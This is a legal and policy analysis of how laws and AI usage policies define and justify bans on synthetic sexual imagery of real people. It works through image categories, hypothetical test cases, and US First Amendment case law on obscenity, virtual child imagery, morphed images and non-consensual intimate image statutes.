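# Drafting prohibitions on synthetic sexual imagery of real people in law and AI model policy

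## The kinds of image and the parts of a prohibition

Synthetic sexual imagery is nude or sexual pictures or video that software has made or altered. It includes a holiday photograph that an app has altered to make the person in it look naked, and a sexual picture of someone who has never existed. Legislators in many countries have banned some of this material, and companies that offer AI image tools forbid some of it in their usage policies. The advocacy group Public Citizen has tracked 63 US state laws on "intimate deepfakes", according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images.

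Most of these rules address an injury to a particular person. They usually prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate pictures that someone makes or shares without the depicted person's consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) counts an image as NCII only if it depicts a real, identifiable adult. A separate body of law covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US statutes call child pornography. Some definitions of CSAM do not require a real child, so a drafter cannot simply apply CSAM rules to images of adults.

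The same software can produce sexual pictures of real people and of people who do not exist. US constitutional law often protects the second kind, so a court may strike down a ban whose wording covers too many of them.

### Five kinds of image

An authentic image is a photograph or video of a real person who was actually undressed, and the wrong lies in taking or sharing it without consent. An altered image is a photograph or video of a real person that someone has changed. Nudification, the use of software to make a clothed person appear nude or partly nude, typically produces altered images. A generated likeness shows a recognisable real person, but it is a new picture rather than an edit of a particular photograph. A wholly invented image depicts no real person. The last kind is an invented image that happens to resemble someone its maker never had in mind.

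An editing tool changes an existing picture. It may replace one region, put one person's face on another's body, or redraw the whole picture in a different style. The result keeps something of the original picture, which an investigator could in principle find. A generator usually starts from a written description and composes every part of the picture using patterns learned from a large collection of training images. Its output may involve no real person, which is why Mai and colleagues think existing laws apply unevenly to the techniques.

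Some images fall between the two kinds. People can adapt a general-purpose generator to one individual with a few pictures of her, and the new images depend on those pictures without being edits of any of them. One study that Mai and colleagues cite counted about 35,000 publicly hosted model variants that could produce non-consensual images of individuals.

How an image was made is also separate from how real it looks. *Pornographic Deep Fakes* (Keren-Paz, 2025), an article on English privacy law, starts by separating the image from its subject. Before deepfakes became common, English law on CSAM already sorted images into photographs, "pseudo-photographs" that look like photographs, and non-photographic images such as cartoons and drawings. Keren-Paz extends the idea to adults with the term "known fake", an intimate image that a reasonable viewer knows to be false because it is a drawing,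 is of poor quality, or is captioned as fake.

The class of image does not determine whether its subject is real or fictional, or whether the subject is identifiable. A cartoon of a naked president identifies the president, although nobody takes it for a photograph. An authentic close-up from a hacked phone may not identify anyone. Superman is identifiable but fictional. A drafter who writes "real" without specifying whether it describes the picture or the person leaves it unclear which images the prohibition covers.

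Chance resemblance is the hardest of the five to classify, because a generated likeness and an invented image with a double could look exactly the same and differ only in how they were made. Measuring similarity does not yet settle the matter. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six synthetic face recognition systems which found, in every dataset, synthetic faces that matched real faces in the training data under a similarity threshold. When people reviewed the matches, however, some showed no visible face, and reviewers disagreed about others. Other research found that human judgments of identity diverge from computed similarity scores, although its test images came from older techniques. No official guidance in England or the United States fixes how close a resemblance must be. Whether a resemblance is due to chance is therefore a matter of degree, since an invented face may derive partly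 from a real person's photograph even where nobody intended it.

### What a prohibition has to settle

A prohibition on synthetic sexual images of real people can have eight parts: the depicted person, the source of the image, its realism, its content, consent, the banned conduct, the required mental state, and the exceptions. Not every law addresses all eight, but omitting one still affects what the law prohibits. For example, a statute with no realism requirement covers drawings unless another part excludes them.

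An extra element can make a ban narrower and constitutionally safer, but it also gives a defendant one more thing to contest. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a Congressional Research Service analysis of the US federal law on publishing intimate images, points out that in a criminal trial the government must prove each element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt.

Person, source and realism together determine which images a ban covers. A drafter may require that the image show a real person whom others can recognise, and must then decide what can identify that person, such as a face, a tattoo or a name in the caption. For source, a drafter can broadly choose between a derivation-based definition, which covers images made from an authentic picture of a real person, and a likeness-based definition, which covers images that show a recognisable person, however they were made. A realism test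 adds the requirement that a reasonable viewer could mistake the image for an authentic one.

The content element of a prohibition sets how much nudity or sexual activity an image must show to be covered. This threshold matters more for synthetic images than it did for authentic ones, because editing software can produce any degree of undress, including swimwear and transparent clothing. A prohibition also needs to define consent and specify what the consent covers, since a person may agree to the making of a picture but not to its publication. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) treats the two separately.

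Jurisdictions differ most in which conduct they ban. Mai and colleagues distinguish five kinds of act: creating the content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing a tool or service that produces it, and providing materials that teach others how to make it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also counts threats to create or distribute such images for financial gain as part of the same abuse. US federal law punishes distributing adult NCII but not creating or possessing it. England and Wales punish creation too, and Minnesota has barred services from letting users nudify identifiable people. Scholars disagree about private creation. Keren-Paz would impose no civil liability for making a fake purely for one's own use, but sees a good case for it if the person depicted finds out.

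Mental state concerns what the accused knew or wanted. The Congressional Research Service explains that "knowingly" typically requires actual awareness of the nature of the material, though courts have sometimes accepted evidence that a defendant deliberately avoided finding out. A drafter can set a higher bar for liability by requiring a purpose, such as an intent to cause harm. Civil law can instead impose strict liability, under which neither knowledge nor purpose matters. Exceptions exclude conduct that the other parts of the prohibition would cover: reports to the police, medical use, and publishing pictures of oneself.

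Companies that write usage policies for AI models face most of the same choices, but a provider often has to decide whether its model should carry out a request before the image exists, based on the typed request and perhaps an uploaded photograph. This affects several parts of the prohibition, because the provider cannot wait to see whether anyone publishes the image or suffers harm.

### Six test cases

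The following hypothetical cases all involve adults. Each puts pressure on a different part of a prohibition.

1. Someone edits a photograph of a clothed woman, without her consent, so that she appears nude. The person is real, the source is authentic and the result looks genuine. Any rule on nudification that misses this case has failed at its main task.

2. Someone places a woman's face on the body of a performer in a sexual picture. Two real people now appear in one image. The woman is recognisable but the body is not hers; the body is authentic, but viewers may have no idea whose it is. Keren-Paz leaves open whether the performer could sue as well, and thinks the answer would depend mainly on whether a privacy claimant has to be identifiable, and also on what privacy she could expect in the original picture.

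3. Someone gives an image generator a person's name and receives a realistic nude picture of her. The user supplied no photograph, and no single photograph underlies the result. To a viewer, and probably to her, it is no different from the first case. A derivation-based definition may nonetheless miss it.

4. Someone generates a nude picture of an invented figure, who turns out to resemble a real woman. An English court met an older version of this problem in *O'Shea v. MGN* (2001), when it dismissed a defamation claim by a woman who looked like the model in a pornographic advertisement. Keren-Paz argues that the ruling should not protect the maker of an invented figure: the advertisement truthfully showed a model who had agreed to pose, whereas an invented nude is true of nobody. He would hold the publisher strictly liable if viewers reasonably take the figure for the real woman. That is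 a heavy burden on anyone who makes invented images, since no one can check a face against every living person.

5. An artist publishes an obviously drawn nude caricature of a politician. Everyone recognises the politician and nobody is deceived. Keren-Paz would extend liability to known fakes, and admits that the proposal is most controversial "for American ears". His own hard example is a 2015 concert leaflet from Israel that showed a sitting member of parliament half-dressed. He regards its attack on her politics as fair, if vile, and objects to the sexual part because it demeans her as a woman. A caricaturist could reply that the two are not so easy to pull apart.

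6. A woman uploads her own photograph and asks an AI tool to change her dress to a bikini. The picture shows a real person, comes from an authentic photograph and looks genuine, just as in the first case. What separates them is her consent and the milder content. The tool, however, may have no reliable way to know that the woman in the photograph is the person who is asking.

### The First Amendment terms

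The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Photographs, videos and the act of creating them all count as speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). A ban on creating images is therefore subject to First Amendment review even if nobody has published them. The Amendment generally binds governments, not private companies, so an AI provider can ordinarily refuse to produce nude images of any kind without raising a constitutional question.

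Government may generally prohibit speech that falls into an unprotected category. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court gave obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct as examples. Child pornography is another. If a law restricts only unprotected speech, courts apply no more than rational-basis review and uphold the law if any conceivable set of facts could justify it. A picture is not unprotected just because it contains nudity or sexual content, because obscenity is a much narrower category than pornography.

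Outside those categories, the level of review depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it targets speech for its subject or message. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The government rarely meets this standard. A ban on intimate images depends on what the images show, so the Congressional Research Service expects that courts could apply strict scrutiny to the federal law.

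Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, such as a limit on the volume of music in a public park, and to laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. Such a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Paxton* the Court used this test to uphold a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, because it considered the burden on adults incidental.

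A legislature cannot qualify for the easier test just by calling its law a regulation of conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado won in the lower courts by arguing that its statute governed professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally. According to Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*, the Supreme Court reversed in March 2026 and held that the statute, as applied to a counsellor's talk therapy, regulated speech by viewpoint.

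In an as-applied challenge, a person argues that a law is unconstitutional in its effect on her own speech, and a win usually leaves the law in force for others. A facial challenge attacks the law as a whole. The challenger must ordinarily show that the law has no valid application or no plainly legitimate sweep, but the overbreadth doctrine makes facial challenges easier in speech cases. Under that doctrine, a court may strike down the entire law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate scope. Even someone whom the state could lawfully punish may raise this argument, because an overbroad law can deter protected speech by people who are not in court.

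The Congressional Research Service compares two Supreme Court rulings that weighed a ban's lawful applications against its unlawful ones. In 2010 the Court struck down a federal ban on commercial depictions of animal cruelty because it could reach hunting videos as well as films of animal fights. In 2023 the Court upheld a ban on encouraging immigration violations after reading it narrowly enough that its lawful applications predominated.

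Facial challenges are nonetheless hard to win. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) requires a court to work out everything a law covers, not just the typical case, then decide which applications are unconstitutional and compare them with the rest. A challenger to a broad ban on fake nudes would cite applications like the caricature in case 5, and the state would answer with applications like the edited photograph in case 1. A court can strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the others. If they do not, the caricaturist could still win an as-applied challenge, which would leave the ban on edited photographs in place.

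## Why US courts protect many sexual images that depict no real person

Sexual images of people who do not exist make up much of the protected speech that a broadly worded ban can reach. Their protection comes mainly from rulings about images of minors, where the government's reasons for a ban are strongest. If the government cannot ban every invented image there, it will find a general ban on invented images of adults even harder to defend. The argument runs as follows:

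1. A sexual image is speech, so a ban on it faces strict scrutiny unless the image falls into an unprotected category.
2. CSAM is an unprotected category because making it harms an actual child.
3. Making an image without any child causes no such harm.
4. The other harms that the government attributes to such images are too indirect to justify a ban.
5. An invented image is therefore protected unless it is obscene, and the government generally cannot punish someone for keeping even an obscene one at home.

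Most of the current dispute is over the fourth step, which the Supreme Court took in 2002, when software could not easily produce a convincing photograph of an invented person.

### Obscenity and the separate rule for CSAM

Before 1982 the Court judged all sexual material by the law of obscenity. *Miller v. California* (1973) set the test that courts still use, and a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts:

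- An average person, judging by the current standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex.
- The work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
- The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), a defence brief to the Supreme Court, explains that jurors apply community standards to the first two parts of the obscenity test but not to the third. A court can also hold that a work is not obscene even if the jury found that it was. A Hoover Institution discussion describes obscenity in everyday terms as basically "hardcore pornography".

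The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982) created a separate category for CSAM. Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookshop, had sold two films. A jury acquitted him under a New York law that required proof of obscenity but convicted him under a companion law that did not. New York's highest court reversed the convictions, partly because the second law could reach medical and educational works that were not obscene.

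The Supreme Court sided with the state and gave five reasons for allowing legislatures more room to regulate. Using children to make such material harms them. The *Miller* test does not address that harm, since a film can have serious value even if making it injured a child. Sales give producers a financial motive. The material rarely has more than modest value. The Court's earlier cases had already accepted that some classes of speech fall outside the First Amendment. The Court added that the images are a permanent record of the abuse, so circulating them injures the child again.

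### The 2002 ruling on images made without a child

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal definition of child pornography beyond images of actual children by adding three provisions. The first covered any sexually explicit picture whose subject "appears to be" a minor, however it was made. The second covered what courts call morphed images, which are innocent pictures of actual children altered to appear sexual. The third covered sexually explicit images advertised or presented in a way that "conveys the impression" that they show a minor.

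A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, a publisher, a painter of nudes and a photographer challenged the first and last of these. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both as overbroad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Nobody had challenged the provision on morphed images, so the Court did not rule on it, but it remarked that such images affect the interests of real children and are in that respect closer to the images in *Ferber*.

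The "appears to be" provision went beyond *Miller* because it ignored artistic value and community standards, and beyond *Ferber* because it did not require an actual child. The Court noted in its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that the provision literally covered a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene, and that films such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty* explored themes within its reach. The "conveys the impression" provision was flawed because it depended on how someone had promoted an image rather than on what the image showed, and it punished later possessors who had taken no part in the promotion.

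The government argued that virtual images were practically indistinguishable from the material in *Ferber*. The Court replied that *Ferber* rested on how CSAM is made, not on what it communicates. An image made without a real child records no crime and creates no victim in its production. *Ferber* had also named simulation as a lawful alternative for works with artistic value, so it could hardly support a law that also criminalized simulation.

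The government's remaining arguments concerned indirect harms. It said that offenders might use the images to seduce children. The Court answered that the state can punish that conduct directly, and that it may not keep material from all adults because some of them could misuse it. The government also said that the images encourage offenders to act. The Court held that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning the images, and that the government had shown only a remote connection with actual abuse.

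The government also argued that real and virtual images circulate together, so the virtual ones sustain trade in the real ones. The Court thought that if the two were interchangeable, virtual images would more likely replace real ones, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do. Finally, the government argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove that the child in a picture was real. The Court refused to allow a ban on lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech that resembles it.

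### Congress's reply

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. Hall and Carpenter quote the Senate report on the bill, which presented it as an attempt to work within the 2002 decision rather than challenge it. Under the report's approach, prosecutors could make their case by showing that a depicted child was virtually indistinguishable from an actual one. The defendant then had a complete defence if he could show that the producer had used no actual minor. This approach addresses the difficulty of proof by moving the burden to the defendant.

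The Act also created a new offence, section 1466A of title 18, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and does not require that the depicted minor exist. In its main form, the offence falls back on the older category of obscenity, which does not require a victim, so the image must be obscene. Producing or distributing such an image nonetheless carries the penalties that apply to CSAM.

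A second form of the offence covers a narrower list of sexual acts and requires only that the image lack serious value. Because it leaves out the other two parts of the *Miller* test, it is more vulnerable to the reasoning that defeated the 1996 law.

Section 1466A does not require an image to look realistic. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), which concerned three anime images, the Eighth Circuit rejected the defendant's argument that the law requires an actual minor. In their petition to the Supreme Court, Hall and Carpenter argue that such a rough cartoon cannot be obscene because no child was involved. This argument confuses child pornography under *Ferber*, which depends on a child's involvement, with obscenity under *Miller*, which has never required a victim.

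Official statements sometimes blur the same distinction. In 2024, when the Justice Department announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of using an AI model to make sexual images of minors, the deputy attorney general said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". But the department charged him under the obscenity statute, so it did not have to prove that the images showed an actual child.

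### Possession at home and the *Anderegg* ruling

Obscenity law, unlike CSAM law, cannot punish mere possession at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had three reels of obscene film in his house, holding that a state has "no business" dictating what someone reads or watches alone at home. Later rulings held that this right does not extend to selling obscene material, importing it or carrying it across state lines. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also refused to extend it to images of actual children, reasoning that Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy a market, not control the owner's mind.

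None of these cases dealt with someone who kept obscene images of non-existent minors at home. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors alleged that Anderegg had generated such images with Stable Diffusion, a model he had installed on his laptop, and had sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under sixteen, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge.

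The government appealed the dismissal, so only the dismissed charge was before the appeals court. The government told the judges that it would base this charge solely on possession in the home, and conceded that none of the charged images depicted an actual child. On 25 August 2026 the three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal.

According to the opinion reproduced in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and that Anderegg's computer and software had both come from elsewhere. The court replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. It added that the requirement exists to give Congress jurisdiction and normally has nothing to do with why the conduct is wrong. The government also cited a sentence from a 2008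 Supreme Court opinion to argue that *Stanley* covered only obscene material involving adults. The court read that sentence as a contrast between obscenity and CSAM, and said that *Stanley* had depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

*Stanley* does allow compelling reasons to override the right, so the government's other line of argument was that protecting actual children is such a reason, as it was in *Osborne*. It offered four justifications:

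- Offenders may use the images to groom children. The court accepted that abusers do this with obscene images, and that realistic ones may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Supreme Court had in mind in 2002. It held that the Supreme Court had nonetheless rejected the same argument.
- Using the images may make sexual activity with children seem normal. The 2002 ruling had left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" with abuse, but the court compared the government's old and new briefs and found the old argument restated.
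- A ban would shrink the commercial market for images of actual children. The court repeated the 2002 answer that producers would not risk abusing real children if invented images met the same demand.
- Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a child is real, and investigators may waste time looking for children who do not exist. The court considered this identical to the argument about proof that had failed in 2002.

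The court also looked at some of the research on whether images lead to abuse and found it inconclusive. A 2021 report by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 percent of offenders convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. The commission's 2012 report had said that most research at the time did not suggest that viewing such material by itself causes people to commit sex offences. Neither finding separates the effect of invented images from that of real ones.

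The *Anderegg* court's reliance on the Supreme Court's 2002 decision is open to dispute. That decision rejected these justifications for a law that banned protected speech, whereas section 1466A(b)(1), the provision in *Anderegg*, reaches only obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect outside the home. A justification too weak to support the first law might be strong enough for the second. The government raised this difference, and the court answered only that the Supreme Court had already rejected each justification. In the court's favour, *Stanley* requires compelling reasons, and the government brought no new evidence.

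### What remains punishable

The ruling leaves three of the four charges against Anderegg in place. It applies only to his circumstances, and as precedent it binds only the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The resulting rules depend on whether an image shows an actual child and, if not, whether it is obscene:

| Image | Distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit image of an actual child | Punishable, obscene or not (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
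| Invented person, obscene | Punishable | Protected (*Stanley*; *Anderegg* for images of minors) |
| Invented person, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected |

The appeals court did not decide whether the government may punish someone who makes obscene images at home and shows them to nobody, because it did not review the trial judge's refusal to dismiss the production charge. Someone who generates an image on a laptop produces it and possesses it at the same moment. If production remains a crime, the right to possess the image gives that person little protection.

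Prosecutors do use the production offence. The Justice Department (2026) reported that a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, had convicted a man in June of receiving child pornography and of using AI to produce obscene images. The obscene images used the likenesses of real celebrities, so the case did not test how the law treats images of wholly invented people.

By early December 2026, there were no public reports of a rehearing request or Supreme Court petition in *Anderegg*, although the government could have filed one without attracting coverage. The ordinary 90-day period for filing a petition ended on 23 November, but a justice can extend it.

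### The objection from realistic generators

Judge Lee, who wrote the *Anderegg* opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by one of the other two judges, asking the Supreme Court for more guidance if a suitable case arises. Several commentators go further. Wilder (2024), in *Virtual Vice*, wrote that the 2002 ruling urgently needs to be reassessed, and Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI producing such material at scale. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that *Anderegg* shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify both obscenity and child pornography law.

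They are right that the facts have changed. The 2003 Senate report predicted that realistic virtual images would remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, so a convincing picture would almost certainly show an actual child, but it is no longer safe to assume that.

The change most strengthens the argument about proof. Justice Thomas agreed with the result in 2002 but warned that technology might one day make it impossible to show that any image depicted a real child. He wrote that the government might then have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful speech. Judge Lee's concurrence, which Law.co prints after the opinion, suggests that technology may have reached that point. It cites testimony that AI-generated images increasingly burden the police, and a warning that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated ones.

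Platforms add to the problem of sorting real material from computer-generated material. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, expects them to report both, because the law requires them to report CSAM and they are unlikely to draw the constitutional distinctions themselves. It is less clear how much of the caseload is computer-generated. According to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), published by the National Association of Attorneys General, the national clearinghouse received about 36.2 million reports in 2023, of which roughly 4,700 were flagged in connection with generative AI. That is a tiny share, but the figure predates much of the improvement in generators.

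*Anderegg* was also a poor case for showing the difficulty, because the government had conceded that the images depicted no actual child. To revisit the 2002 ruling on this ground, a court would need a record showing that prosecutors had lost cases, or never brought them, because nobody could tell whether a child was real.

Realism adds less support to the other arguments. A more convincing image does not settle whether such images encourage abuse or help offenders groom children. The market argument could support either side. Cheap generators might displace images of actual children, as the Court assumed they would. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), a child-protection group's response to the ruling, objects that models learn from existing images. Judge Lee likewise raised the possibility that demand for generated images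 could increase demand for real ones as training material, but thought the record contained too little evidence to decide.

None of this defeats the premise from *Ferber*, because an invented image has no victim, however real it looks. The critics' best case is therefore for a narrow rule on photorealistic images that investigators cannot tell from photographs of actual children. That case would not justify the 1996 wording, which also covered paintings and films with adult actors. Obscenity law already allows the government to prosecute people who distribute the worst invented images, so the practical gap is smaller than some of the criticism implies. It consists mainly of home possession and realistic images that are not obscene.

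### Wholly invented images of adults

The *Ferber* category has no equivalent for depictions of adults. Pornography made with consenting adults is protected unless it is obscene, and a picture that involves no performers can hardly have less protection. A state may punish someone for distributing an obscene picture of an invented adult, but not for merely keeping it at home. Federal law is also milder for obscene depictions of adults than for those of minors. Section 1466, on the trade in obscene matter, covers producers who intend to distribute or sell the material, whereas section 1466A, on depictions of minors, punishes production itself.

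A ban on all synthetic sexual images of adults would have to survive strict scrutiny for any images that are not obscene. Laws usually restrict intimate images to protect the person shown, but a wholly invented image shows no real person. The argument about proof does not carry over well either, because it depends on invented images resembling a class of pictures that are always illegal, and most authentic sexual pictures of adults are legal.

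Courts might come to accept broader obscenity laws. Candeub (2026), in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, suggests that the Supreme Court's approval of age checks for pornographic websites in *Paxton* may signal that judges are more open to regulating pornographic images. But *Paxton* concerned children's access, and the Court restated the *Miller* test without widening it. Generated pictures may still be found obscene under the existing test. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court said that a single explicit scene does not settle the artistic merit of a work, but a picture generated on its own has no surrounding work to give it value.

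Obscenity is a poor guide to the hard cases about real people, because the *Miller* test does not depend on who is in the picture or whether she agreed to it. If the edited photograph in case 1 shows only nudity, it is probably not obscene, however badly it injures the woman. The third part of the test protects the caricature in case 5 because it has political value. An explicit picture of an invented adult can meet all three parts even though it injures nobody. A ban limited to obscene images would miss many of the edited photographs that prompted it, so a law against nudification needs a justification based on the person depicted.

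## What justifies banning fake sexual images of identifiable people

US courts have developed two lines of reasoning about sexual images of identifiable people, one for fake, morphed images of actual children and the other for authentic intimate images of adults. Fake sexual images of adults have something in common with both kinds of image, but neither line of reasoning fits them completely.

### Morphed images of actual children

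Federal law classes a picture as child pornography if someone has "created, adapted, or modified" it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court did not rule on this provision in its 2002 decision on virtual images, so lower courts have had to decide whether the First Amendment protects morphed images. In the leading cases, the defendant had combined a child's face from an innocent photograph with a sexual picture of an adult, so nobody had abused a child to make the image.

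The Second Circuit's *US v. Hotaling* (2011) upheld John Hotaling's conviction for possessing fake sexual images that he had made from ordinary photographs of six girls. He argued that the images merely recorded his fantasies. The court asked whether they affected the interests of actual minors, and held that they did, because the girls were the only recognisable people in them. The girls risked damage to their reputations and suffered from knowing that an adult they trusted had exploited their pictures. The court also gave weight to the fact that Hotaling had added the girls' names to many of the files and formatted them for a website, although there was no evidence that he had published any.

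In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a man who made the images for use in court. Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, testified for defendants in child pornography cases that a viewer could not know whether a picture showed a real child. To demonstrate this, he altered stock photographs of two children. Their families sued, and the court upheld an award of $150,000 to each child, the statutory minimum, without proof of specific losses. It compared the injury to defamation and considered it irrelevant that Boland had shown the images only in courtrooms.

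The Sixth Circuit added that nobody needs a morphed image for an artistic purpose, since an adult or a computer-generated child would create the same visual effect. That argument does not apply to political caricature, because an artist who wants to mock a particular politician cannot do it with somebody else's face.

The best argument for protecting morphed images comes from *United States v. Stevens*, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on depictions of animal cruelty. The Court said that child pornography was a special case because its market was intrinsically related to the underlying abuse, which suggests that an image made without abuse should remain protected. Clifford Mecham, who had used his granddaughters' faces in morphed images, made this argument in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mecham* (2020) and lost. The court replied that the Supreme Court's earlier decisions had also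 relied on harm to children's reputations and feelings, and that one paragraph in *Stevens* had not discarded that reason. It also noted that the legal definition of child pornography has always included some images that record no sexual abuse, which Mecham's rule would also have protected.

In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit accepted the argument from *Stevens* but upheld the conviction of Jeffrey Anderson, who had sent a morphed image of an eleven-year-old relative to the girl herself. The court held that the image did not belong to the unprotected category, so it applied strict scrutiny and found a compelling interest in the child's psychological well-being. This injury followed directly from the image, unlike the harms the government alleged in 2002, which depended on what a viewer might do later. Anderson objected that the body was obviously an adult's and that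 he had sent the picture privately. The court answered that the harm can exist regardless of how real the image looks or how few people first see it.

Only the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *State v. Zidel* (2008) reversed a conviction. Marshall Zidel, a photographer at a children's camp, had given the camp's director discs containing morphed images of campers, and the state charged him with possession. The majority reasoned that a child suffers no demonstrable harm if only the possessor sees the image. It said any harm would depend on later distribution, and a state may not punish speech merely because it makes another unlawful act more likely. Justice Hicks dissented, arguing that a child can be a victim of sexual exploitation without taking part in the activity shown (quoted in Sun Journal, 2008).

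These courts disagree less than their reasoning suggests. None of them protected the distribution of a morphed image, and Zidel accepted that a state could punish it. They differ over possession, but the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley v. Georgia*, the ruling on obscene films kept at home, could give Mecham a defence, because he had not argued that it did.

The Eighth Circuit's approach is the useful one for a law about adults, even though it gives the images more protection. A state can try to satisfy strict scrutiny for any law, whereas the other federal courts enlarged a category that exists only for children. The Eighth Circuit's findings that the injury falls directly on the person shown and does not depend on realism also apply readily to adults. However, courts had accepted the interest in protecting minors as compelling long before morphed photographs existed, and a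 state that bans fakes of adults can't rely on that interest. It has to establish a different compelling interest.

### Authentic intimate images of adults

State courts have accepted such an interest for authentic images. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service counted six state high courts that had upheld NCII laws against free-speech challenges, one of them in a non-binding opinion. Most of these courts applied strict scrutiny.

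In *State of Minnesota v. Casillas* (2020), the defendant had used a former girlfriend's television login to get into her other accounts. He found a video of her having sex with another man, sent it to 44 people and posted it online. The trial judge upheld the statute he was charged under on the theory that it covered only obscenity. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed, noting that a man who shared a picture of his wife breastfeeding, against her wishes, might break the law even though the picture is not obscene. The court also refused to recognise substantial invasions of privacy as a new category of unprotected speech. It then applied strict scrutiny to the statute, without deciding whether a milder test would have been enough.

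It found a compelling interest in the health and safety of victims. It cited research on post-traumatic stress and depression, reports of suicides, and evidence that employers reject applicants whose names bring up nude pictures in a search. Five limits persuaded it that the statute was narrow enough:

- The statute defines the image closely. It must show a sexual act or intimate parts, the person must be identifiable, and the defendant must have had reason to know that she expected privacy when the image was made or obtained.
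- The defendant must share the image intentionally. Negligence or even recklessness is not enough.
- Seven exemptions cover, among other things, law enforcement, medical treatment, images from commercial settings, matters of public interest, and research.
- The person shown must not have consented to the sharing, and the defendant must have had reason to know this.
- The statute reaches only private speech, which has less First Amendment protection than speech on matters of public interest.

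The defendant argued that a civil remedy would have been narrower. The court replied that the First Amendment limits civil and criminal penalties in the same way, and that criminal defendants have better procedural safeguards. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has since used the ruling in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification services.

The Illinois Supreme Court reached the same result in *People v. Austin* (2019) under an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. Bethany Austin had discovered her fiancé's messages with a neighbour, including nude photographs, on a tablet linked to the couple's shared account, according to JOLT Digest's *People v. Austin*. The court had two independent reasons for applying intermediate scrutiny. It considered the statute content-neutral, because the same picture is lawful to share with consent and unlawful without it, and it considered the pictures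 a purely private matter. It compared the statute with laws against disclosing medical records, biometric data and Social Security numbers.

The claim that the Illinois statute is content-neutral is doubtful, because it applies only to pictures of nudity or sexual acts, which looks content-based under the Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The argument from private speech is stronger, and the Minnesota Supreme Court also relied on it. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, defends the Illinois approach on broader grounds, arguing that courts should weigh speech against privacy in these cases instead of starting with a strong presumption that the law is invalid.

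The courts also disagreed about what intent a statute must require of the defendant. Vermont's statute requires an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown, according to Justia's *Vermont Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. Illinois has no such requirement. According to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019), the Illinois majority thought that requiring an intent to cause distress would defeat the law's purpose, while the dissent preferred a civil claim.

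In *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2018), the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the stricter statute under strict scrutiny. *Vermont Supreme Court Dismisses Nonconsensual Pornography Prosecution* (2019), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called this surprising because many overlapping laws suggested that less restrictive alternatives existed. Justice Marilyn Skoglund dissented, and Courthouse News quoted her objection to a state role in "protecting people from their own folly".

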